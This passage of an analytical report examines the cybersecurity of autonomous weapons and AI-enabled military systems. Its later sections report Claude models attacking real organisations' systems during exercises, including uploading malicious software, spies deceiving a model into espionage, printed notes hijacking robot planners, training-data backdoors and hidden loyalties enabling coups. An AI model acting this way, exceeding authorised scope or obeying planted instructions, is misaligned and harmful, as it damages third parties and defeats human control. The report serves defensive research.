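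In January 2025 Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, reported that the Defense Department's weapons testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for evaluating weapons against threats such as AI and cyber attack. DOT&E's latest annual review, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March 2026, said it had too little data to judge whether the collection of systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations would hold up under cyber attack, and repeated advice from the previous two years.

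The office has meanwhile shrunk. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records that in May 2025 the defense secretary ordered the office to cut civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by law. The office then removed 90 of the 173 weapons that were on its oversight list that month, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Pentagon had cancelled or merged some of those programmes, but the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee others.

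The services' own test organisations can still attack a weapon before soldiers get it, but without that oversight the service buying the weapon has more say over whether the test was good enough. Managers are also under pressure to hurry. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found in July that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver technology quickly and within budget, and a manager who is already late is reluctant to order a retest. Fewer alarming findings over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence that weapons had become safer.

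### The Army's prototype command network

One recent assessment was leaked. It covered Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network meant to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The Defense Post reports that the defence firm Anduril won a contract of nearly $100 million to develop it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks later.

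On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the NGC2 prototype, signed a memo advising the Army to treat it as "very high risk". Chiulli thought an adversary was likely to gain lasting access that nobody could detect. The main findings, according to Particle's *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, were that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no record of what users did, and several applications from other companies had severe flaws.

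The first of these is the insider problem again. The missing record may be worse, because if a false order had gone out over the network, investigators would have struggled to establish who sent it. These faults also mattered for weapons. An article on Anduril's website on 30 September, cited by The Sunday Guardian, praised the network's performance in an exercise where soldiers fired 26 live howitzer missions.

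Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which may be true, since the memo also covered other companies' applications running on that platform. Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, reported that the Army said it had dealt with several of the risks. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said the developers had resolved most problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work.

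The Army's account is believable. An early prototype is much easier to update than a missile in service. An official who finds faults before deployment and reports them bluntly in writing is doing the job properly. The memo describes what an intruder might do, and nobody has reported an actual intrusion. But the programme with 20 known flaws also had a solution. A retest by a red team would show whether the Army's repairs worked, and the Army has not published one.

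### AI lowers the cost of breaking in

Skilled attackers used to be scarce and expensive, which gave badly defended systems some protection. The 2018 study cites a RAND estimate that the most skilled could earn $200,000 to $250,000 a year or more, far above government pay, and test officials complained that staff left once they had gained experience. AI is now taking over part of the attackers' work.

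On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for practising attacks. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no weakness planted for a model to find. The two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April the institute had reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to succeed against a small, weakly defended network.

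*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and cost of $429. The institute had spent five months building the range, and its chief executive had expected the range to last much longer.

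Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence that the model is reliable on this network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about one time in twenty. But every run used the same network, so the result is weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

Several conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the testers had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems were watching for intruders and responding. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that a network setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than the institute had intended. One standard security feature was off, and the network was small and had no real users.

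The safeguards are the condition least likely to hold back a hostile state. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its restrictions. AISI found that such models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months in its 2025 evaluations and by less in a later one, though it warned that they might not match the latest jumps as quickly. A missing defender is a bigger gap in the evidence. A competent security team might notice a 15-hour intrusion, and the experiment cannot show how often. (The weapon crews in the earlier tests, admittedly, missed intrusions that went on for weeks.)

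Attacks have become cheaper, as a rough comparison shows. An expert paid $250,000 a year for 250 working days costs $1,000 a day, so the two people who took over a weapon system in a day cost about $2,000. That would pay for about twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost of $168. The targets were different, and the $168 excludes the cost of the people who set up the experiment. But an attacker who can afford twelve attempts instead of one does not need each attempt to have a high chance of success.

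Real attacks are changing more slowly. In early November officials had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the flood of newly discovered flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. None of the weaknesses involved was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is bad news for owners who have left ordinary flaws in their weapons for years, assuming nobody would look for them.

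### Why a company network is not a weapon

Nobody has published a test in which an AI model took over an armed drone, and the British result is a poor substitute for one.

| | The simulated company | An armed drone in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | Windows machines of a widely known kind | Often specialised equipment and software |
| Connection | The model began with access to the network | A radio link, which may be encrypted, jammed or switched off |
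| Time available | 15.4 hours in the median run | Often an hour or two |
| Success | Administrator control of one group of computers | The drone does what the intruder chose |

An intruder with administrator control of an office network can read and change a great deal, but that access alone does not give him the key to a drone's orders. But specialised equipment protects weapons less than it might seem to. GAO noted that many weapons use commercial and open-source software and inherit its flaws, and that they can be entered in more ways than their owners tend to think.

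The result matters more for the ordinary networks around a weapon, such as those in a contractor's offices or a maintenance depot, because they are much more like the simulated company's network. The contractor's network that one red team had to leave alone was one of these. An owner can limit the damage by keeping signing keys off such networks and dividing the keys between custodians, as described earlier.

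Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. A red team that once had 41 hours with a weapon could have AI systems attack a laboratory copy for months, and repeat the exercise after every software change. This is probably the best use of the technology here, but the copy has to be isolated. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. He also cites a British official's view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

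That imbalance is worse for weapons, because finding flaws is getting easier much faster than repairing them. AISI measures the length of task a model can complete reliably, based on how long the task would take an expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, a pace that newer models have since exceeded. If a weapon's owner needs six months to test an update, at that pace the length of task attackers' models can complete will more than double before the update is installed. A programme that repairs one flaw in twenty would gain little from an AI that finds two hundred more.

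However long it searches, a red team can't prove that software has no flaws, because it may have missed some. For that reason, DARPA tried flying a helicopter on software that mathematicians had proved free of certain flaws.

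## DARPA's helicopter with mathematically verified software

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017. It set out to build vehicle software without the kinds of flaw that attackers usually exploit, and it hired a red team to check the results. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, the officials who managed the programme, describe the work in *The HACMS program* (2017). Researchers first tried their methods on a small quadcopter that everyone in the programme could examine. Boeing's engineers then applied the same methods to the Unmanned Little Bird, a two-tonne helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot.

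The red team was not allowed attacks that needed physical access, but it knew everything about the vehicles, including the source code. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that team members also sat in on design meetings. Some weapon programme officials had complained to GAO's auditors that testers got more help than a real enemy would. Here, that help makes the results stronger evidence that the software was secure, because the testers mostly failed after the first trial.

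### Four attempts to take over the aircraft

| Trial | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the programme, original software | Six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code | Took over the quadcopter in flight and shut out its operator; broke into the helicopter within an hour |
| End of phase 1, rebuilt quadcopter | Six weeks with all documents and source code, attacking by radio | Nothing |
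| End of phase 2, both aircraft | Another six weeks, plus administrator control of the part of the computer that ran the camera | Wrecked the camera software, but could not get any further or disturb the flight |
| Helicopter flight, February 2017 | Rogue camera software and an infected USB stick already on board | Compromised some subsystems, but the flight continued safely |

According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that nobody could hack the original helicopter. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that the testers could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

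The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. They proved that the new software never reads or writes memory it should not, which removes one of the most common ways for attackers to break in. They also proved that the drone discards any message that is malformed or fails authentication, and that it eventually acts on every genuine order that reaches it, though jamming can still block orders.

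The helicopter first flew with a verified kernel in July 2015, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*. By February 2017 the programme was willing to attack it in flight with people on board. DARPA mentions two test pilots, while *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* mentions one safety pilot, who never touched the controls. The pilots could not tell the new software from the old by how the helicopter flew.

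In August 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON and invited people to attack it. Gernot Heiser (2021), one of the kernel's developers, reported that they failed. A few days' effort by volunteers is weaker evidence of security than six weeks' work by professionals with the source code, but the volunteers included people the programme had not chosen.

### Proving a program correct

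Formal verification uses an argument that covers every possible run of a program. The counter that stops replayed orders is small enough to serve as an example. The drone stores the number of the last order it obeyed, *L*, which starts at zero. It obeys a correctly tagged order numbered *n* only if $n > L$, and then sets *L* to *n*.

The engineer starts by writing a specification: the drone never obeys the same order twice. She then models the program, which here means listing what it remembers and the one step it can take. The proof needs a statement that stays true however long the program runs, known as an invariant:

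$$L \ge \text{every order number obeyed so far}$$

The invariant is true at the start, because the drone has obeyed nothing. Suppose it is true when a message arrives. If the drone discards the message, nothing changes. If the drone obeys it, *n* is greater than *L* and therefore greater than the number of every order already obeyed, so the order is new. Setting *L* to *n* then keeps the invariant true. The invariant therefore holds after any number of messages, whatever an enemy sends.

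Finally, a computer checks every step of the proof against the rules of logic and rejects any gap. Suppose the programmer had typed ≥ instead of >. A tester who replays order 41 after order 57 will see the drone refuse it, and may conclude that the counter works. The proof fails, because *n* could equal *L*, and the drone would obey a replay of its most recent order. A careful tester might think of that case too, but nobody can test every case, because a 30-bit counter allows about $10^{27}$ possible sequences of just three messages.

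The proof covers only the model, which has no step for a power cut. If the drone loses *L* when it restarts, it may accept old orders again, even though the proof is still valid.

### The seL4 kernel and a hijacked camera

Real aircraft run far too much software to prove all of it correct. HACMS instead proved the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what each program can reach. Its kernel, seL4, has only about 10,000 lines of C. Researchers in Australia spent two person-years writing it and another 11 proving that the code meets its specification. The proof runs to about 480,000 lines.

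Each program on seL4 runs in its own compartment and holds a list of permissions that the kernel stores and the program cannot edit. Take a simplified drone with five compartments:

| Compartment | May send to |
|---|---|
| Camera | Picture transmitter |
| Order receiver | Order checker |
| Order checker | Flight controls |
| Flight controls | Picture transmitter |
| Picture transmitter | Nothing on board |

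Five compartments could have 20 one-way links between them, but this design allows only four. If an attacker takes over the camera's software completely and tries to write to the flight controls' memory, the kernel blocks the write because the camera has no permission for it. The attacker can't reach the flight controls through the picture transmitter either, because the transmitter cannot send to anything on board.

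This guarantee rests on two of the theorems proved about seL4. The first says that a program can never gain authority beyond what the original policy allows, and the second that it can never change data the policy does not let it change. Both hold for any program the attacker might write.

The attacker can still send false pictures. If a commander or a target-recognition program acts on them, the weapon may do the wrong thing even though the software compartments remained isolated from one another. Officers had raised the same danger about doctored Predator video.

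The real aircraft were more complicated than this example. On the quadcopter, the component that checked orders also relayed pictures to the ground, so the camera had a route to the flight computer through that component. Safety therefore depended on it as well as the kernel. The helicopter used its camera for navigation, so its mission software had to check the camera's data before relying on it. Its flight computer also kept an unverified commercial operating system. In *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) considered this acceptable because the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

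A designer can also undermine a verified kernel's protection by giving the camera a permission it should not have. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that building on a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified. HACMS tools generated permissions from the design automatically, with proofs for much of that step. But the argument from those permissions to the security of the entire aircraft remained informal.

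### What the proofs left open

DARPA writes that nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important kinds of attack, but records that vulnerabilities remained at the end.

Some of them came from wrong specifications. The testers got an air vehicle to violate its geofence, the software limit meant to keep it inside a permitted area. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking badly. But Cofer and colleagues state that the testers found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft. Both accounts can be right if the geofence met its specification but the specification did not match what its writers intended. In that case, a weapon could leave its permitted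 area even though its software met the specification.

Other vulnerabilities were in communications security, much of which the programme had ruled out of scope early. Draper also found that people who were not experts in the tools could overestimate the guarantees they had.

Hardware is another gap, since the proofs assume that the processor works and that nobody has tampered with it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the other things users must trust, including about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor and 1,200 lines that run at start-up. The proof that secrets do not leak also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long another one takes. The list is short for an operating system, and reviewers can use it to decide what to check. But the proofs no longer apply if an enemy captures the drone and attacks the chip itself.

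A proof that software is correct does not guarantee that its sensor data is accurate. If false satellite signals shift the drone's computed position, the drone can cross even a perfectly specified geofence while its software behaves exactly as proved.

Neither the proof about orders nor the tag protects against stolen keys. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may order the aircraft to do anything, including crash, and wrote that there is no straightforward defence if an attacker takes over that user's identity. They were right not to have the software reject a legitimate commander's orders, but this means the proof protects anyone who holds the key, including an attacker.

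Learned components are the hardest to verify, because a proof needs an exact specification and nobody can define, in terms of pixels, what distinguishes a rocket launcher from a lorry carrying pipes. Engineers can prove narrower things about the software around such a component, for example that it cannot release a weapon outside a given area, but they cannot prove that the component recognises targets correctly.

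### Proof compared with a passed red-team test

Suppose experts think there is a 90% chance that a complicated system has a flaw that would let an enemy take control, and that a good red team would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists is still

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1} \approx 64\%$$

The test is worth doing, but passing it leaves more doubt than people tend to assume. If its assumptions hold, a proof can make one kind of flaw almost impossible, but it doesn't make other kinds less likely.

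The best evidence that verified software lacks the errors its proof rules out comes from tests of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. According to Fisher and colleagues, the computer scientist John Regehr reported 325 bugs in C compilers in 2011, using a tool that generates random test programs. One of the compilers tested, CompCert, has a proof of correctness, and its bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. Testing CompCert for about six years of processor time revealed no errors of the kind the proof ruled out, although every other compiler tested had them.

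HACMS shows the same division of labour. In the verified components, the red team found no memory errors and no breaks in the isolation between compartments. It did find the geofence problem, which no proof would have caught because the specification was wrong. A weapon's owner should therefore want both proof and testing, with the testers spending most of their time on the specification and the assumptions.

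Proofs also remain useful for longer than test results as attackers improve. A passed test shows only that one team failed to break in with the skills and tools it had that year, and AI models have since become much better at breaking into networks. The proof that the camera cannot write to the flight controls applies equally to an AI attacker. Such an attacker would have to look for a way in through something the proof does not cover, and proofs usually leave something out.

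### From research aircraft to military equipment

DARPA has since used the HACMS tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems* lists a secure communication device based on seL4 that several defence forces have deployed. The programme for the kernel's 2026 conference, seL4 (2026), includes a talk by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on its ten years of work with seL4, including real deployments. Another talk describes putting seL4 on the Throwbot, a small reconnaissance robot that soldiers and police throw into dangerous places, where an enemy could easily pick it up and take it apart. A version for the US Army's robotic ground vehicles has reached the proof-of-concept stage.

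Shull (2026), a Pentagon official, counts more than 20 successful transfers of DARPA's methods to military purchasing programmes in the presentation *Provable Security*. The slides do not name them, so it is hard to judge how much of each system is covered by a proof. None of these accounts identifies an autonomous weapon in service that runs on verified software.

The main obstacle has been a shortage of experts. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that fewer than 5,000 people worldwide were expert in these methods. DARPA (2023) announced a successor programme, PROVERS, to build tools for ordinary engineers and reduce the work of repairing proofs. By 2025, a team led by the aerospace company Collins had its drone mission software running unchanged on seL4. Cofer (2025), in *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System*, reports that the software completed a surveillance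 mission with several drones in a simulation that included the real type of processor. Part of the software had to run elsewhere because seL4's support for multiple processor cores was unfinished.

A Senate committee has also told the Pentagon to produce a strategy for moving DARPA's methods into production. Shull's draft answer has five levels, from an automatically extracted description of a system's structure, through memory safety, to full proofs of security against a defined threat. This is sensible because a contractor who cannot reach the highest level can still deliver something that an inspector can check. The danger is that "formal methods" in a contract could come to mean only the lowest level.

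### AI and the cost of proofs

In May 2026, verified code was still so expensive to write that companies rarely used it in production, according to Yao's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). AI is starting to change that. It is unusually well suited to writing proofs because a checker accepts or rejects each one, whereas somebody has to find out whether ordinary AI-written code works. A model can therefore fail many times with little consequence, and its user need not trust it.

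*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools. The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. If every theorem had taken the original team equally long, about two and a half of the 11 person-years of work would remain. The real saving would be smaller, since the remaining theorems are probably the hard ones, and people had already worked out which theorems to prove.

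When proofs are easy to produce, most of the risk moves to the specification. An AI that writes both the specification and its proof can pass the checker by proving something too weak to matter, such as that the drone never obeys an order with a negative number. Someone who understands the mission has to read the specification and decide whether it meets the commander's needs. Collins Aerospace (2026) uses language models to write specifications for software that reads incoming data, reasoning that people can inspect specifications more easily than code. Its partners in PROVERS are building AI agents that write models, code and proofs, and a person validates the properties at fixed points in the process.

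### Objections about cost, scale and updates

The HACMS air project cost $18 million over four and a half years, according to Computerworld's *Secure UAVs step closer following NICTA tests*. That is $18,000 per drone if spread over 1,000 drones, over half the price of a LUCAS, but only $180 per drone if spread over 100,000. The figure includes much research that nobody has to repeat, and seL4 is free to use. So cost is a serious objection for a small fleet with unusual software, but a weak one for drones that an army buys in very large numbers.

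A stronger objection is that proving all the software would take too much work. At seL4's rate, proving the 87,000 lines of the helicopter's original mission software would have taken about 96 person-years, and a modern autonomous weapon has much more code than that. The programme dealt with this by proving the parts that enforce separation and check orders, and isolating the rest in compartments. This works when a small proven component can block any dangerous behaviour, but less well when safety depends on many large components all being correct.

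In a war, the most important objection to verified software is that it is hard to update often. Defense and Munitions, in an article on a PROVERS contract, notes that engineers have to rewrite current proofs whenever the code or specification changes. An army that changes its drones' software every week to get round new jamming cannot wait months for new proofs.

The first of two good replies is that computers can do more of the repair. Gerwin Klein, who helped to verify the kernel, told its 2025 conference that the share of Arm processor platforms with a verified seL4 had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. He also reported that one new platform needed no work by proof specialists (seL4, 2025). Moving proofs to new hardware therefore takes much less work than it did, though adding new functions may still be slow.

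The other reply is that most updates can leave the proofs unchanged. If the camera software runs in its own compartment, engineers can replace it every night without invalidating the proof that it cannot reach the flight controls. The weapon programmes in GAO's audit that needed months to test an update might save a good deal of time this way, because a faulty update could do less damage.

The target-recognition model may well be the software that changes most often in an autonomous weapon. It can also have its own compartment, and a small verified program can prevent the warhead from arming outside the approved area and hours. Within those limits, the model still determines what the weapon attacks, and the kernel will reliably pass on its output even when the target is wrong.

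## AI systems misled about who is giving the orders

Some AI systems take instructions in ordinary language, and people can lie to them about who has authorised what. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its Claude model and traced it to a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the spies passed their work off to the model as authorised defensive work. The company concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them.

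The model did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The model also invented some passwords and presented public information as stolen secrets. Anthropic had records of what its model did, so its account of that is probably reliable, but outsiders cannot easily check the attribution to China.

The spies used accounts on Anthropic's service that allowed them to give the model tasks, but they lied about having permission to test the thirty organisations. All their instructions would have passed the tag and counter checks in the earlier example, which establish who sent an order and whether it is new, but not whether the sender has the right to order that particular act.

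### Claude models that broke into real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. An outside partner had built the exercises, which required Claude to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. Nobody intended to deceive the models, but the instructions said they had no internet access when, because of a setup mistake, they did. The models were running without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests.

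On 30 July Anthropic wrote that the models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. It revised that explanation in September. It had replayed the incidents with edited evidence and found that the models discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded malicious software to a public library used by programmers worldwide. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in its written reasoning about 1% of the time.

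Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, recognised that the company was real, and attacked it anyway on the assumption that it was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the moment with different additions:

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
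| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence about permission made a difference to Opus 4.7, but more evidence that the company was real did not. This is encouraging for commanders, though the effect of an instruction can fade quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task, it stopped at once in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more steps since. These runs lasted hundreds of steps, so a commander who states the limits only once, before launch, cannot count on a model of this kind to respect them for the whole mission.

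In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, which are newer models. The simulations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparison is more useful than the rates. Isolating the tests properly would have prevented these four incidents, but models sometimes need a real internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which Britain's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

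None of these systems was a weapon, and most weapons in service have no language model to mislead. Their AI recognises and follows objects. However, language models are moving closer to targeting decisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites reports that American forces in the 2026 war with Iran used Claude inside Maven, a Pentagon system that finds possible targets for people to consider.

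Like other AI systems, an autonomous weapon can receive a genuine order, run unaltered software and still be wrong about what the order covers. Armed forces are especially exposed to confusion between exercises and real operations because they train with the same equipment they fight with. Telling the AI that it is in an exercise is therefore a poor safety measure, and leaving the warhead off is much better.

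### Drones that misread what they see

An AI system can go wrong in three ways that need different defences. It can misread a scene, obey an instruction that someone planted in the scene, or carry a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour from its training that a particular trigger sets off.

The best published drone experiment on misreading involved consumer drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera picture and flies so as to keep the box the same size. Things look smaller when they are further away, so if the box shrinks, the drone flies closer. If the box shrinks to a fraction *s* of its height, the drone settles at

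$$d_{\text{new}} = s \times d_{\text{old}}$$

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) gave an umbrella to the person a drone was following. The umbrella's pattern made the drone's software fix on a small part of it, so the drone moved closer, as if the person were getting away. The researchers flew each of three commercial models ten times. One model, which started 12 metres away, never crashed, but in six flights it came within 9 metres, close enough for the researchers to catch it with a net gun. The other two models follow people at about 2 metres. One crashed in six flights and the other in eight.

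Ten flights is a small sample, and six successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The drones were also cheap and flying close to their targets, and only one of the umbrellas worked on them. Still, it worked on moving aircraft outdoors, and the researchers had not seen the drones' software.

Wilson and Donnelly, in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare*, describe the same kind of tracking in Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance. An attack drone is supposed to fly at its target, so drawing it closer would not protect the target. The experiment matters for weapons because it shows that a printed pattern can control what such software follows.

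It also shows how useful a captured AI model is to an attacker. The researchers designed some of the patterns with full knowledge of a tracking model. In recorded video, these patterns scored an average of 54 out of 100 for effectiveness against that model, but only 4 against others.

The defences the researchers tried did badly against an attacker who had prepared for them. One alarm, which checks whether the box moves as a pedestrian would, caught 61% of the basic attacks but only 3% of those adapted to avoid it. Another gave a false alarm two thirds of the time when someone opened an ordinary umbrella. A second kind of sensor would probably help more. A drone that measured its distance by laser would detect that the person had not moved away, even if the camera software indicated otherwise.

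### Instructions planted in the scene

Newer robots can use a vision-language model, which takes in both pictures and text, to plan what to do. In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested whether a printed note could override the operator's instructions. They showed photographs of a table with fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets to three models and told each to put a fruit in the blue basket. In some photographs, a note on the table contained a different instruction.

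Over 5,670 trials, including some with a harmless note, the planted instructions worked 27% of the time with GPT-4o, 29% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5% with Qwen3-VL-32B. Neither the harmless note nor notes that looked like ordinary labels ever changed the outcome. Notes presented as coming from an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked between 57% and 80% of the time with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the researchers worded the command.

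The models noticed the conflict. In 99.9% of the successful trials, the model's written explanation mentioned the note and then gave it precedence over the operator. When the operator gave a more detailed command that spelled out the whole sorting rule, Gemini's failure rate rose from 21% to 41%, apparently because the command now contained a rule that could be rewritten through the notes.

No robot moved in this experiment, and the models tested are old by the standards of December 2026. Newer models may not be safer, though. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of wearable cameras, larger models were generally easier to mislead in this way, and Gemini 3 was among the most susceptible.

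Samarakoon and colleagues tried three simple defences. Telling the model to ignore any text in the scene prevented 75–100% of the otherwise successful attacks, depending on the model. Asking the same model, in a separate query, whether its plan matched the original command prevented 85–100%. Covering all text in the picture before the model saw it prevented all of them. These are good results, but the researchers did not test the defences against someone trying to get round them.

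The underlying problem is that a weapon authenticates orders too early. Its receiver can check the tag on a commander's order and discard forgeries, but the order then goes into the same model as the camera picture. The model handles the order like any other text, including words in the picture. Designers need to keep orders separate from camera input so that nothing in the picture can count as an order.

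Covering all text would also stop a weapon from reading the word "hospital" on a roof. A sensible rule would let text in the scene make the weapon hold fire but never permit it to attack. An enemy could then protect an ammunition store by painting "hospital" on it, even though the laws of war forbid misusing protective emblems.

### Backdoors from training

A backdoored model behaves normally until it meets its trigger, which is why, as *StepTrigger* (2026), a study of legged robots, points out, it may pass standard validation. Some arithmetic shows how little a passed test proves. If the trigger turns up by chance in one picture in a million, and testers try 100,000 pictures, the chance that they see it even once is

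$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

In service the trigger's rarity gives no protection, because the enemy supplies it.

Researchers have repeatedly shown such backdoors in robots. The backdoors in *State Backdoor* (2026) worked more than 90% of the time across five robot-control models and five real-world tasks, without affecting normal performance. The trigger was the starting position of the robot's arm, so searching the camera images for suspicious objects would not have revealed it. The backdoor in *AttackVLA* (2025) made physical robots carry out a sequence of actions the attacker had chosen. An attacker may not need to corrupt much data. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), corrupting 1% of the training examples was enough.

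All of these attackers could alter the training data. That is a big assumption for a weapon but not an absurd one, because armies buy pictures and models from contractors, who buy from others. A November 2026 study found a weakness in the obvious safeguard, which is to inspect each supplier's data before using it.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data which has almost no effect alone can create a backdoor when someone adds clean data. In their simplest experiment, they trained a small program to read handwritten digits, some of which they had marked with a white patch and wrongly labelled as sevens. Without clean versions of those digits in its training data, the program misread 9.8% of other patched digits as sevens. With 9,000 clean versions added, it misread 60.5%. With 9,000 other correctly labelled digits added instead, the rate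 was 6.2%, so extra data alone does not explain the effect.

They attribute this to the poisoned data, in which the patch always appears with the task, so the program cannot learn from that data alone which of them goes with the odd answer. Clean examples show that the task alone does not produce that answer, so the program links it to the patch. The researchers saw a similar effect in language models. One model trained only on poisoned data gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of questions when the trigger was present, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. Mixing in clean data raised the figure to 15.7%.

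The researchers used small models and poisons they had built themselves, and nobody has shown the effect in a military system. If it occurs there too, an inspector could train a test model on one contractor's pictures, find nothing wrong, and approve data that becomes dangerous when combined with the rest of the training data. Testers should therefore examine the finished model as well as each contractor's data.

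Clarke and colleagues also suggest removing anything that identifies the data's source before mixing it. They have not tested this as a defence, but it looks promising. When they removed the trigger from the training data in one of their language experiments, the backdoor disappeared in all nine versions they tried.

DARPA's SABER programme for testing battlefield AI began in 2025 and is meant to take such work out of the laboratory. It is assembling a red team to attack AI-enabled ground and air vehicles in operational exercises, using physical, electronic and software methods. These exercises are a better test than experiments with photographs of fruit, but their detailed findings will probably stay secret, like those of the red teams in GAO's audit.

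### Hidden loyalties

The person who plants a backdoor may be on the weapon's own side. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that military AI could be given a hidden loyalty to a few insiders, such as a head of state, a senior officer or the head of an AI company. Seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse, but replacing them with machines removes that check. The paper also argues that an AI system with a hidden loyalty might pass it on to the systems it helps to build, and that a fairly small loyal force might be enough to seize power, as in some past coups.

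The insiders would gain the practical ability to give orders, while the state would keep the recognised right to do so. No outside enemy would be involved, and every key and signature could be valid.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could take control of autonomous weapons by building a hidden loyalty into them, and no such case is publicly known. The published backdoors produce one behaviour in response to one trigger. A useful loyalty would have to work in situations its makers had not foreseen and stay hidden for years from colleagues, auditors and rival suppliers. In its four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Drones also need people to fuel, arm and repair them, and those people can refuse.

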